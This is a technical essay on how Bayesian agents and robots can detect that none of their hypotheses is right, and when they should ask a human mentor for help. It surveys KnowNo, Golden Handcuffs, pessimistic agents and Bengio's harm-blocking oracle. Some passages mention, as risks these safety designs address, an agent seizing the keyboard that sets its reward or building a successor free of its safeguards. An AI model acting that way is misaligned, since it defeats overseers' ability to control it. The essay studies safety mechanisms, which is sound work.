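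To reduce the number of questions a robot asks, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to keep wrong actions below the threshold whenever the right action was above it. With a target of 95%, the robot asked at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. In 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, it asked at 6% of steps instead of 11.7%, and 98% of its plans were correct. But the robot always chose from the same six actions, such as turning left or picking something up, with no catch-all. New objects never made the right action unavailable, so these results provide little evidence of what the robot would do if the list were incomplete.

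Researchers have also extended the approach beyond single robots that plan in words. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to communication among several agents. *INSIGHT* (2025) generates help requests for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests how such models behave when an instruction's premise conflicts with the situation.

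### When the right plan is missing

KnowNo's guarantee covers scenarios where every plan the model wrote is wrong, since "an option not listed here" counts as the right answer in them, but it covers them only as part of an average over all scenarios. Suppose 20 of the 400 calibration scenarios are of this kind, and the model gives the catch-all a score near zero in all of them. The threshold has to let through the right answer in 341 scenarios, and all 341 can come from the other 380. The robot then meets its target of 85% without recognizing any case in which the list was incomplete. Ren and colleagues report overall success rates but no separate figures for these cases.

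Such a failure can be harmless or serious. If two wrong plans reach the threshold, the robot asks for help, and the person sees that neither is right and stops it. If only one wrong plan reaches it, the robot carries that plan out. Both count as failures under the guarantee, which doesn't limit how many are serious.

The guarantee also fails if the robot moves to a place where the model's lists more often omit the right plan. In the example, the robot succeeds in about 90% of the scenarios where a listed plan is right and in none of the others. If the others make up 30% of cases in a new home instead of 5%, its success rate falls to about 63%. The program wouldn't detect the change, because the catch-all's score would still be near zero. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions, where it succeeded 80% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4.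 With so few scenes, the lower figure could be due to chance. They don't report how often the right plan was missing from the list.

Ren and colleagues name three further conditions: the model's input text must describe the relevant objects, the robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the person must answer correctly. The second condition did not always hold in the kitchen, where the robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time, so it completed 76% of tasks even though 87% of its plans were correct. The first condition is a bigger problem for a catch-all. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the model may assign a high probability to the plastic one because nothing in its input indicates that an object is missing.

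### Whether models choose "none of the above"

How well the catch-all option works depends on whether its score rises when every other option is wrong. Tests of this usually remove the right answer from a multiple-choice question. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) replaces it with "none of the above" after checking that the question still makes sense, then asks models either to answer immediately or to reason step by step first.

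*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) applies a similar test to six models that answer questions about videos. Without the right answer among the options, the models were almost as confident in their wrong choice as they had been when the right answer was available. They usually gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero. The researchers tried that option in each of the four positions in the list for one model, and this did not solve the problem.

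In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three commercial "decision models", which return a probability for each item on a list instead of text. The models were Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The tests included 995 requests that none of the listed software tools could meet and 153 human rights cases in which the state had violated none of the listed articles. When no choice was correct, Jev and d1 still answered every time, with average confidence between 49% and 87%. Although the probabilities have to add up to one, an even split over the ten choices would have given each only 10%.

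A designer would not have expected this from the three models' performance on ordinary questions. When exactly one choice was correct, their confidence differed from their accuracy by only 1 to 14 percentage points on average.

Munot also gave the models five identical copies of a correct choice, which should each have received 20%. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores was 17 to 26 points for Jev and 37 to 79 points for the other two, which favored the first copy. KnowNo shuffles its options, which prevents a consistent bias for or against the catch-all, but the catch-all's score in any one decision may still depend on its position. Uneven scores can also hide an ambiguity. When someone told Ren and colleagues' robot to put a soda in "the drawer", there were two drawers, but only a plan for the top one, which the person happened to mean, reached the threshold.

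Calibration can't fix a catch-all score that stays near zero. If incomplete lists are rare, as in the example with 20 scenarios, they have little effect on the threshold. If they make up 80 of the 400, the other 320 can't supply the 341 right answers, so the threshold drops to near zero. Nearly every option then passes, and the robot asks for help almost every time. A designer could give the catch-all its own threshold, calibrated only on scenarios where the list was incomplete. The robot would then recognize most such scenarios, but if the catch-all scores no higher in them than in ordinary ones, the robot would again ask for help almost every time.

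### Corrections that no known goal explains

A robot can also look for signs that its list is incomplete in what people do. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that learns a person's goal by watching or feeling how they move it. Its explicit hypotheses are sets of weights, θ, on features such as the cup's distance from a table or a laptop. Each θ assigns a cost to every path the arm could take, and the robot expects people to prefer cheap paths:

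P(path | θ, β) is proportional to e^(−β × cost of the path under θ)

The number β measures how closely the person follows the goal. If it is high, they nearly always choose one of the best paths, and if it is zero, they move at random. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer it along with θ, so that if a person's movements fit none of the known goals, the robot would infer a low β for all of them.

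A low β works much like a catch-all. When β is zero, every path is equally probable whatever the goal, and this uniform distribution can serve as a coherent stand-in for the catch-all's likelihood. Low values of β become more probable when no listed goal predicts the movement better than chance.

In the first experiment, 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. When Bobu and colleagues asked them to avoid a laptop, which was among the robot's features, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 movements. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among its features, β was low for every goal. But when they changed the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The wrong hypothesis fit these paths well enough that the robot concluded with high confidence that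 the person cared about the laptop, and it gave no warning.

There were also false alarms. People who were supposed to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the path that the robot's formula rated best lowered it at once. One such movement was not enough for the robot to identify the goal, even though its model included the relevant feature, but all 12 together were.

For physical corrections, where someone pushes the arm while it is working, the robot needs a faster estimate. It compares the push u with the gentlest push u\* that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

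β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Someone who pushes the arm straight down to bring the cup closer to the table is using little more force than necessary, so β is high. Someone who twists it to stop the cup from tipping may also lower it slightly, but there would have been a much easier way to do that, so β is low. The robot turns this estimate into a probability that its features explain the push, and learns in proportion:

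new θ = old θ − α × P(explained) × (change in features)

where α sets the speed of learning. Bobu and colleagues compared this rule with one that always learns at full strength. Twelve people each corrected the robot in four tasks. In two of them the robot lacked the feature that needed correcting, which was the cup's distance from the table in one and its angle in the other. In those two, the new rule brought the robot's behavior significantly closer to what the person wanted (p = 0.001). In the others there was no significant difference. Participants also reported that the robot learned fewer things they had not intended to teach it.

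This protects the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot also largely ignores a person who is trying to tell it something new, and it still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead stop and ask for clarification when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, but they didn't test this. The threshold would need calibration, because the size of β has no fixed meaning, and the robot can't tell a clumsy person from one with an unfamiliar goal. They also warn that a robot with a richer set of goals will nearly always find one that fits a single movement, so it would need many varied examples before it noticed that a goal was missing.

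### Agents that learn missing variables from an expert

A robot that asks for clarification also needs a way to use an answer that refers to something outside its model. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, designed agents that can add missing parts to their description of a problem. The agent describes each situation by the values of a set of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million possible situations, and an agent unaware of one variable can distinguish only half as many.

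The robot learns that its model is missing a variable mainly from an expert's advice. Suppose the robot records where each bowl is but not what it is made of, and the expert says that one bowl is better for the microwave. If the bowls are the same in every respect the robot records, its model can't explain this advice without a new variable. This conflict shows that the model is incomplete, so the robot doesn't need to calculate a probability for the catch-all.

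In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), Innes and Lascarides report that their agents reach optimal behavior in problems with about a million situations, while earlier agents, which found new possibilities by exploring at random, did so in problems with about a thousand. The experiments used ten decision problems, each with more than two million situations. In each of 100 simulations, an agent learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, some from its own trials and some from the expert's messages.

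In those experiments, the expert volunteered advice when the agent behaved worse than she would tolerate, and the researchers varied her tolerance. A less tolerant expert speaks up sooner, but still only after she has seen the agent act badly. Such mistakes do no harm in a simulation, but an agent that could put a metal bowl in a real microwave needs to ask before it acts.

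## Agents that hand over to a mentor when the unknown looks dangerous

An agent could ask for help before making a mistake if it treated unfamiliar situations as dangerous until a mentor had shown otherwise. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes such an agent, which tries to maximize reward, a number it receives after each action. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After long experience of rewards near 1, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose, like an employee whose pay is too good to risk.

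### When the agent hands over

Before each action, the agent calculates the expected value of its best plan, where value is an average of future rewards that gives later ones less weight. If the expected value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action instead.

Suppose the agent believes that with probability p its reward will be −L from now on, whatever it does, and that otherwise its reward will always be 1. The expected value is then

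(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

which reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L at 99, the agent hands over once p is 2%. With L at 9 it waits until p is 20%, and with L at 999 it hands over at 0.2%. Since the true rewards are never negative, L does not measure how bad a real disaster would be. It only sets how sensitive the agent is.

A designer could use this rule with a catch-all by assuming that the reward will be −L if none of the explicit hypotheses is true. If the catch-all's prior share is 1% and L is 99, the agent hands over when the share reaches 2%, which takes a Bayes factor of just over two, compared with 99 for the 50% threshold in the first section. The lower threshold causes more false alarms, which could occur in up to about half of all checks even with a coherent stand-in likelihood. With L at 199, the agent would hand over before it had seen any data.

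Ebtekar and Cohen represent possible disasters with explicit hypotheses rather than a catch-all, so they don't need a stand-in likelihood. Suppose a kitchen robot has a model that has predicted everything well so far. A modified copy of that model makes the same predictions until a metal bowl first goes into the microwave, and then predicts a reward of −L forever. Both give the past data the same likelihood, so no amount of experience with plastic bowls can distinguish them. If it takes ten extra bits to describe the metal bowl, the copy starts with 1/1,024 of the original's prior probability, and that ratio stays the same until a metal bowl goes in.

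If these are the robot's only two models, putting the metal bowl in the microwave has a p of about 0.1%. A robot with L at 99 might do it. With L at 2,049 or more, the robot would choose something else, and if it found the bowl already in the microwave, it would hand over to the mentor. If the mentor had once microwaved a metal bowl and the reward had stayed normal, that would have refuted the copy, and the possibility of this particular disaster would no longer keep the robot from doing the same.

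### Every program as a hypothesis

Nobody could write out a disaster hypothesis for every event that might matter, so Ebtekar and Cohen use a universal mixture, an idea that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Each hypothesis in the mixture is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program n bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The mixture includes every program, so it also includes a disaster copy of every model for every event that a program can recognize.

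The weight of these copies at a given moment depends on how easily a program can single that moment out. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts exactly then. "Halt the first time a metal bowl enters the microwave" is a short program. An ordinary moment on an ordinary day usually has no such description, and the program has to specify it by number. The related stopping probability adds up 2⁻ⁿ over all the programs that halt at that moment. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

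P(reward is −L from now on | history) ≥ c × stopping probability

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language.

In the proof, the probability of the history cancels out, so the agent becomes wary when something new and easily described happens, regardless of how well its models have predicted the data. This differs from a catch-all, whose share of the probability rises when the other hypotheses fit the data poorly. If a designer kept the trigger but replaced the mixture with two models that both predicted a reward of 1 forever, the agent would never hand over, even if both models fitted the data badly.

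Novelty also causes false alarms. The millionth step, for example, is new and has a short description because a million is a round number. If L is large enough for the safety guarantee to cover events that simple, a mentor has to act on that step even if nothing unusual is happening.

### The price of the two guarantees

The agent also lets a mentor take over at random, because it would stay ignorant if it always left novelty to its mentors and never learned from them. At step t, it does this with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that slowly lengthens. If each future step counts for 1% less than the one before, then around the millionth step the agent has a 1% chance at each step of handing over for about 230 steps, so mentors still act about 70% of the time. Around the trillionth step, they act about 4% of the time.

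This is enough for the agent to learn what its mentors can do. Ebtekar and Cohen count how many of the first T steps leave the agent with noticeably worse prospects than its best mentor would have from the same position. They prove that the expected count grows more slowly than

T^(2/3 + ε)

for any positive ε, however small. Leaving out ε and any constants, that is 10,000 steps in the first million and a million in the first billion, so the proportion shrinks toward zero. The standard is the best mentor, which may be well short of the best possible behavior. They also limit the number of times the agent hands over for safety. If w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount per step (0.99 in the example), the expected number over the agent's whole life is at most

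L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

With L at 99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, this comes to about 690,000 steps.

The safety guarantee covers any event that a program can recognize from the history. Let K be the length of the shortest such program. The agent, acting on its own, can take an action that brings the event about for the nth time only if

n × log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K − C)

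where the logarithm is to base 2 and C is another constant. If L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent can never be the first to cause the event. If L is a thousand times larger than that, the first 36 occurrences must all come from mentors. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it, because the guarantee holds for all sufficiently simple events at once. If mentors never cause a simple catastrophe, neither does the agent.

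The difficulty is that L doubles with every bit in the event's description, and a larger L keeps the mentors in charge for longer. The formula also applies to the event "a step has been taken", which has a very short description and happens for the nth time at step n. If the designer sets L just high enough to cover a catastrophe that takes 30 more bits to describe, mentors must take all of the first 2.4 million steps. At 100 extra bits, about a dozen characters of text, they must take more than 10²⁶ steps, so in practice the agent would never act on its own. A program that recognized a real catastrophe from a robot's camera images would surely be much longer than that.

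Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to show whether L can be tuned to a useful level. They also name other limits. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors could not. The mentors have to be safe even in situations that the agent's earlier actions created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over afterward might be unable to stop it.

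### Assuming the worst plausible case

The design simplifies an earlier one. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. If the worst case for every plan is a reward of zero forever, the agent hands over to the mentor. It may also hand over when the mentor would do better according to a mentor model and a world model drawn at random from its posterior.

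Cohen and Hutter illustrate informally why this might help. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward measures how satisfied its operators are or just the number that someone types on a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. The pessimistic agent leaves it alone because seizing it would earn little under the first model. This works only if the agent has kept the first model.

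Their safety proof uses the same kind of disaster copy, which follows the true model until some event happens and then gives zero reward. The event must be one that the agent's models have enough computing time and memory to detect. The agent avoids being the first to cause the event, throughout its life, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (weight of the disaster copy)

where the weight is the copy's prior. If the true model has a prior of one in a thousand and the copy has a thousandth of that, a guarantee of 99% requires a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the weight of the true model, and β could then be lower. As time goes on, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero, but they give no rate for either.

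The two agents can react differently to the same beliefs. Suppose one ordinary model has a posterior of 95.5%, and 45 disaster models have 0.1% each. With β at 95%, the pessimistic agent keeps only the ordinary model and carries on. The Golden Handcuffs agent adds up the probabilities of the disaster models and gets 4.5%, which is enough for it to hand over to the mentor when L is 99. Adding them up seems better when many kinds of disaster are each improbable, as one would expect of dangers nobody has identified.

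### Cautious oracles and Scientist AI

Worst-case reasoning can also check the actions of a separate agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories, one of which is true, although nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to an action can't be lower than the true probability. But if the set is large enough, every action will look dangerous under some theory. The method therefore keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is never below the true probability of harm.

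The test used a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally probable theories of how the arms paid out, and the true one was always among them. A guarantee at the 90% level would need an α below about 0.0001. When α was near zero, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but also earned little reward. When α was large, the method usually underestimated the harm from dangerous arms. For values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories.

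None of this helps if every theory in the committee is wrong. As with any misspecified model, the posterior can settle on theories that are close to the truth on average but miss a rare danger. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to avoid relying on a prior that gives weight to a fully correct model.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the same research program proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It could also estimate the harm from another AI's proposed actions and block those that are too risky. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, a predictor that learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language. If giving an answer seems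 sufficiently more likely to cause harm than withholding it, the system returns "noprediction", which can trigger a safe fallback such as calling a mentor.

The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. It defines danger by the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. If the posterior doesn't account for a hazard, an honest predictor reports a low probability of harm and the system releases the answer. A designer could ask the predictor for the probability of "a danger nobody has thought of", much as KnowNo scores "an option not listed here", but the posterior for that statement would need to be based on some evidence.

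### Whether a broad enough prior makes the catch-all unnecessary

A universal mixture seems to solve the original problem, because a list of every program leaves out no obvious "something else". Cohen and Hutter call the assumption that the truth is on their list "innocuous" when the list is this broad. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, disagrees, because the list still assumes that a computer program could generate the data, and that assumption is hard to evaluate.

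There is a good reply where prediction is concerned. Sterkenburg proves that a mixture's total log loss, a standard measure of forecasting error, exceeds that of any forecaster in it by at most the logarithm of one over that forecaster's weight. For a program 1,000 bits long, this is about 1,000 bits, however much data there is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) stresses that such a bound holds for every sequence of observations, whatever produced it. So even if no program predicts the world perfectly, the mixture does nearly as well as the best one.

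The safety guarantee of Golden Handcuffs is robust in a similar way. Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the true environment has positive weight, and their results on performance and the number of hand-overs depend on that weight, but their safety proof doesn't use this assumption. If the true environment were missing from the mixture, the agent might hand over far too often or do worse than its mentors, but it still would not be the first to cause a sufficiently simple event. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee and the oracle's both need the true model to be included.

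The assumption is most doubtful when the world contains other agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the grain of truth problem. Each agent needs a list of the others' possible strategies that includes the ones they will actually use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why adding to the list may not help. If one agent adds another's strategy to its list, its own best strategy may change, and the new one may be missing from the other agent's list. Solutions exist for some classes of agents, but the one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* uses strategies that, as the title indicates, a computer can only approach in the limit.

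*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) discusses a different approach, in which each hypothesis describes only part of the environment and an adversary may choose the rest. The agent tries to do as well as someone who knew the right partial description but not the adversary's choices. These hypotheses allow for the unknown without assigning it a likelihood, but one of the partial descriptions must still be true.

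A bigger problem in building these agents is that no computer can calculate the universal mixture. Sterkenburg explains that a program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on the right forecast, but it can never tell how far off the current one is. The agent has to stop and act at some point, and if it uses a computable rule for when to stop, it becomes a computable forecaster. By Putnam's argument, some string then follows a definite rule that the agent never learns. The complete mixture includes that rule, but the approximation in effect leaves it out, so an agent that uses the approximation still needs a catch-all.

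The approximation also makes the results depend again on the designer's choices, including the choice of programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A string of all zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones in one language and more complex in another. Defenders of the mixture reply that forecasts based on different languages converge as data accumulate, but Neth shows that computable approximations may not converge. For Golden Handcuffs, the language also determines which catastrophes are simple enough for the guarantee to cover, a dependence left implicit in the constant C.

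An approximation that is accurate on average can also make large errors in a particular environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a forecaster whose expected log loss is at most η bits worse than the exact mixture's. Its extra squared error is of order η when averaged over environments according to the prior, but can be of order η/w in a single environment with prior weight w. If η is 0.001 and w is one in a million, the extra error in that environment can be around 1,000, compared with an average of around 0.001. In their construction, the forecaster copies the mixture until a rare opening sequence appears, then guesses at random for a long time. The mixture gives that opening such a low probability that the guessing adds almost nothing to the average loss.

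Disaster hypotheses are rare in the same sense. Suppose they have a combined prior of 0.1%, and a neural network trained to imitate the mixture gives them only a thousandth of that. This mistake would raise its expected loss by less than 0.01 bits over the agent's entire history, so training would hardly correct it. But when something new happened, p would be about a thousand times too low, and the agent would carry on without its mentor.

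## When the catch-all's share grows and when it does not

The catch-all's share depends on average predictive performance, so it can shrink even when every explicit hypothesis is badly wrong. A trigger based on the share can therefore miss the problem, much as a neural network that forecasts well on average can fail to predict a rare disaster. A short calculation shows when this happens.

### The growth rate

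Suppose the stand-in is coherent and gives each new observation a probability in light of the earlier ones. Call this probability xᵢ for the ith observation, and let mᵢ be the probability that the explicit list gives it. After n observations,

ln(posterior odds) = ln(τ / (1 − τ)) + ln(x₁/m₁) + … + ln(xₙ/mₙ)

Let q be the true probability of an observation. Since x/m equals q/m divided by q/x,

average of ln(x/m) = average of ln(q/m) − average of ln(q/x)

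Both terms on the right are Kullback–Leibler divergences, the measure of distance from the truth in the first section. On average, therefore, each observation changes the log odds of the catch-all by

(divergence of the list from the truth) − (divergence of the stand-in from the truth)

Gelman and Shalizi give the same result for hypotheses on a list, where the posterior concentrates on the one with the lowest divergence. If the list contains the truth, the divergence of the true hypothesis goes to zero and the catch-all's share cannot keep growing. If every explicit hypothesis is false, the catch-all is true, but its share still grows in the long run only if its stand-in predicts better than the best explicit hypothesis.

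A finite list's divergence settles at that of its best hypothesis, but an infinite list can do better than any single member. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which half the points were noisy and the other half lay exactly on the true line. Every model on the list assumed equal noise everywhere. The posterior moved to ever more complicated curves, although the simplest model was closest to the truth. The mixture of these curves had a better log score than any single model but estimated the line poorly. In such a case, a catch-all's share would grow more slowly than the best model's divergence suggests, despite the agent's poor estimates.

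### A biased coin and an alternating one

Suppose an agent's only explicit hypothesis is that a coin is fair. The stand-in is that the coin has some other fixed bias, with every bias equally probable, and τ is 1%. For an exact sequence of n tosses with h heads, the two likelihoods are

x = 1 / [(n + 1) × (n choose h)] and m = (1/2)ⁿ

The share reaches one half when x/m reaches 99.

If heads comes up 60% of the time, the divergence of the fair-coin hypothesis is

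0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

per toss. A stand-in that assumed a 60% bias from the start would need about 228 tosses to push the share to one half. The actual stand-in has to learn the bias first, which lowers its likelihood by a factor of about 16, so the share gets there after about 365 tosses.

Now suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails. The fair-coin hypothesis gives every toss a probability of one half when the outcome is certain, so its divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, 34 times as large as before. But the stand-in's predictions depend only on the numbers of heads and tails. After 100 tosses there are 50 of each, and the stand-in predicts the next toss no better than the fair-coin hypothesis does. The catch-all's share has fallen to about 0.13%, the same as if a fair coin had landed heads 50 times in random order.

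| What the coin does | Divergence of the fair-coin hypothesis | Long-run divergence of the stand-in | Catch-all's share, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 60% of the time | 0.020 | 0 | One half after about 365 tosses |
| Heads 55% of the time | 0.005 | 0 | One half after about 1,600 tosses |
| Fair, with 50 heads in 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.13% after 100 tosses |
| Strict alternation | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.13% after 100 tosses |

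A designer can improve the stand-in by making it a mixture. Suppose half its weight stays on an unknown bias and the other half covers 1,000 simple patterns, including alternation that starts with heads. The catch-all's share then passes one half after 18 tosses of the alternating coin, while the coin with 60% heads takes about 400 tosses instead of 365. Each added pattern delays the rise only slightly because evidence for a pattern that fits doubles with every toss. But the designer still has to think of the patterns, and a stand-in with this much content is effectively an explicit hypothesis.

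### Jaynes's defective widgets

*Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's book *Probability Theory*, gives a classic example of how such a reserve can work. Eleven machines make widgets. Ten of them produce one defective widget in six, and the eleventh one in three. A robot picks a box at random and tests widgets from it to find out which kind of machine filled it.

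Suppose the first 50 widgets are all defective. With only two hypotheses, the robot's probability for the one-in-three machine comes within about one part in 10¹⁴ of certainty. A person would suspect that something had gone wrong, so Jaynes adds a third hypothesis, that the machine has broken down and 99% of its widgets are defective, with a prior of one in a million. At first this hardly changes the robot's conclusions. But each defective widget is about three times as probable under the new hypothesis as under the one-in-three hypothesis, and almost six times as probable as under the one-in-six hypothesis. The probability of a breakdown is about 37% after ten defective widgets and about 63% after eleven.

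Jaynes compares the third hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which does nothing until someone needs it. He also describes a "threshold of skepticism" at about 79.4% defective widgets. If the long-run proportion is lower, the probability of a breakdown goes to zero. At the threshold, the 99% and one-in-three hypotheses have the same divergence from the truth.

The breakdown hypothesis guards against only one kind of error. Suppose 70 of the first 100 widgets are defective. The one-in-three hypothesis is clearly wrong, but the breakdown hypothesis fits even worse, because it makes 30 good widgets almost impossible. Its probability falls to about 10⁻²⁷, and the robot is again practically certain that a third of the widgets are defective. If the breakdown hypothesis had made every defect rate equally likely, with the same prior of one in a million, its probability would have reached 68% after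 50 widgets with 35 defective. Its narrow prediction was therefore a much bigger obstacle than its tiny prior.

Jaynes wrote that a robot that suddenly doubted a true but startling fact would be dangerous, so he wanted its users, rather than the robot, to decide when to add an extra hypothesis. The worry is reasonable for an agent with a mentor, because the mentor's most useful advice may be surprising. But his approach requires users to foresee when the robot's list of hypotheses will fail.

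### Errors that past data do not show

No stand-in can reveal an error that has not yet affected the data. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) tested two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on a problem of this kind. Each had to find the equation for a quantity that declined smoothly except for a narrow peak, which covered 7% of the range of one input. The starting data missed the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the models proposed equations and chose two new measurements.

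GPT-6.1-Sol measured inside the peak in only one of 32 trials and never found the right equation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured inside it in 19 trials and found the equation in seven. Random measurements would have hit the peak about 82% of the time. The best equations so far were all smooth curves, which agreed with one another across the gap where the peak lay. GPT-6.1-Sol in particular kept measuring where its equations disagreed most, although they typically differed there by less than the measurement noise.

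Neither model had a catch-all, but one would not have helped, because the smooth curves fitted all the data. The catch-all's share would not have grown until a measurement landed well inside the peak, when it would have jumped. In a larger set of 64 trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 19 produced a reading at least ten standard deviations above the smooth curve, and in 16 of those the top-ranked equation gained a peak.

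Cang proposes spreading early measurements across the unexplored gaps. A simple rule that always measured the middle of the widest gap hit the peak in all 32 trials. This suits a laboratory, where an unexpected reading does no harm. But a robot that has never seen a metal bowl in a microwave would discover its error only by causing the accident. Such an agent needs a trigger for new situations, like the one in Golden Handcuffs, as well as one for bad predictions.

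### A reserve worn down by normal data

The share also shrinks when nothing is wrong for a long time. If 10,000 tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the likelihood of the "some other bias" stand-in is 80 times lower than that of the fair coin, and the catch-all's share falls from 1% to about 0.013%.

This is right if the coin can never change. But if somebody then swaps it for one that lands heads 60% of the time, the share needs about 2,400 more tosses to reach one half, compared with 365 for an agent that starts fresh. The smaller share accounts for only part of the delay. The first 10,000 tosses also left the stand-in's estimate of the bias close to one half, and the new tosses have to outweigh them.

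Forecasters have a standard remedy called fixed share. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) credits it to Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth, who wanted to forecast nearly as well as the best expert when the best expert changes over time. In the version in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010), the agent first updates as usual, then takes a fraction α of all the probability and redistributes it according to the prior:

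new share = (1 − α) × (posterior share) + α × τ

The share can therefore never fall below ατ. With α at zero, this is ordinary Bayesian updating and there is no floor.

With τ at 1% and α at one in 1,000, the floor is one in 100,000. In the coin example, the catch-all's share stays far above the floor, at about 0.95% after the 10,000 even tosses, because each redistribution restores what the last toss removed. But if the agent applies the method only to the catch-all's share, it still needs about 1,900 tosses to notice the new coin. If it also returns a thousandth of the stand-in's weight to the original even spread over biases, it needs only about 500.

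There is good evidence that fixed share helps with forecasting. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) used it to combine forecasts of hard-drive failures. Every version with a sharing rate of at least 1/T, where T is the number of forecasting rounds, beat the best single forecaster. When an agent uses fixed share as a trigger, though, each redistribution gives the catch-all another chance to grow by luck. If the agent runs long enough, it will raise a false alarm about a fair coin.

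### Harmless errors and rare disasters

Gelman and Shalizi note that with enough data a statistician can reject almost any model in use, since none is exactly true. A model needs only to resemble the world closely enough in the respects that affect the decision. A catch-all's share does not reflect whether it does. If a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, someone who bets a dollar on tails at even odds loses a cent on average, and few people would seek advice over that. Yet with the uniform stand-in, the catch-all's share passes one half after about 210,000 tosses and then continues toward one.

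The opposite mistake is more serious. Suppose an agent believes that an action causes a disaster once in a million tries, when the true rate is once in 10,000. A perfect stand-in for the catch-all predicts the true rate and again has a prior share of 1%. One disaster multiplies the catch-all's odds by 100, but the uneventful actions before it have usually lowered those odds enough to keep the share below one half. In most runs, the agent asks for help only after the second disaster. The divergence between the two rates is small because disasters are rare under both, and it doesn't depend on how bad the disasters are.

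### What asking is worth

An agent could take the consequences into account by comparing the cost of asking, c, with what asking might save. Let s be the catch-all's posterior share and G the average loss that asking would prevent if the catch-all is true. Suppose also that the mentor would do the same as the agent if the truth is on the list. Asking is then worthwhile when

s × G > c

that is, when the share exceeds c/G.

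Suppose a question takes a dollar's worth of the mentor's time and the catch-all's share is 5%. If the unlisted possibility is that a bowl will scratch the counter, at a cost of $10, asking saves 50 cents on average, so the robot should carry on without asking. If the bowl will instead start a fire, at a cost of $1,000, asking saves $50 on average. The catch-all includes both possibilities but doesn't specify how probable each is relative to the other. Without that information, we can't calculate G or the likelihood of the data under the catch-all.

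An agent can calculate this value for an explicit hypothesis. The food inspector, for example, can work out what replacing her test strips would save if they are contaminated. A stand-in allows part of this calculation if it predicts the relevant outcomes. "Some other bias" predicts future tosses, so an agent can use it to value a bet on the coin. But the stand-in for Bayesian doubt specifies only how well an unknown theory would fit past measurements, so an agent can't use it to predict the results of an action.

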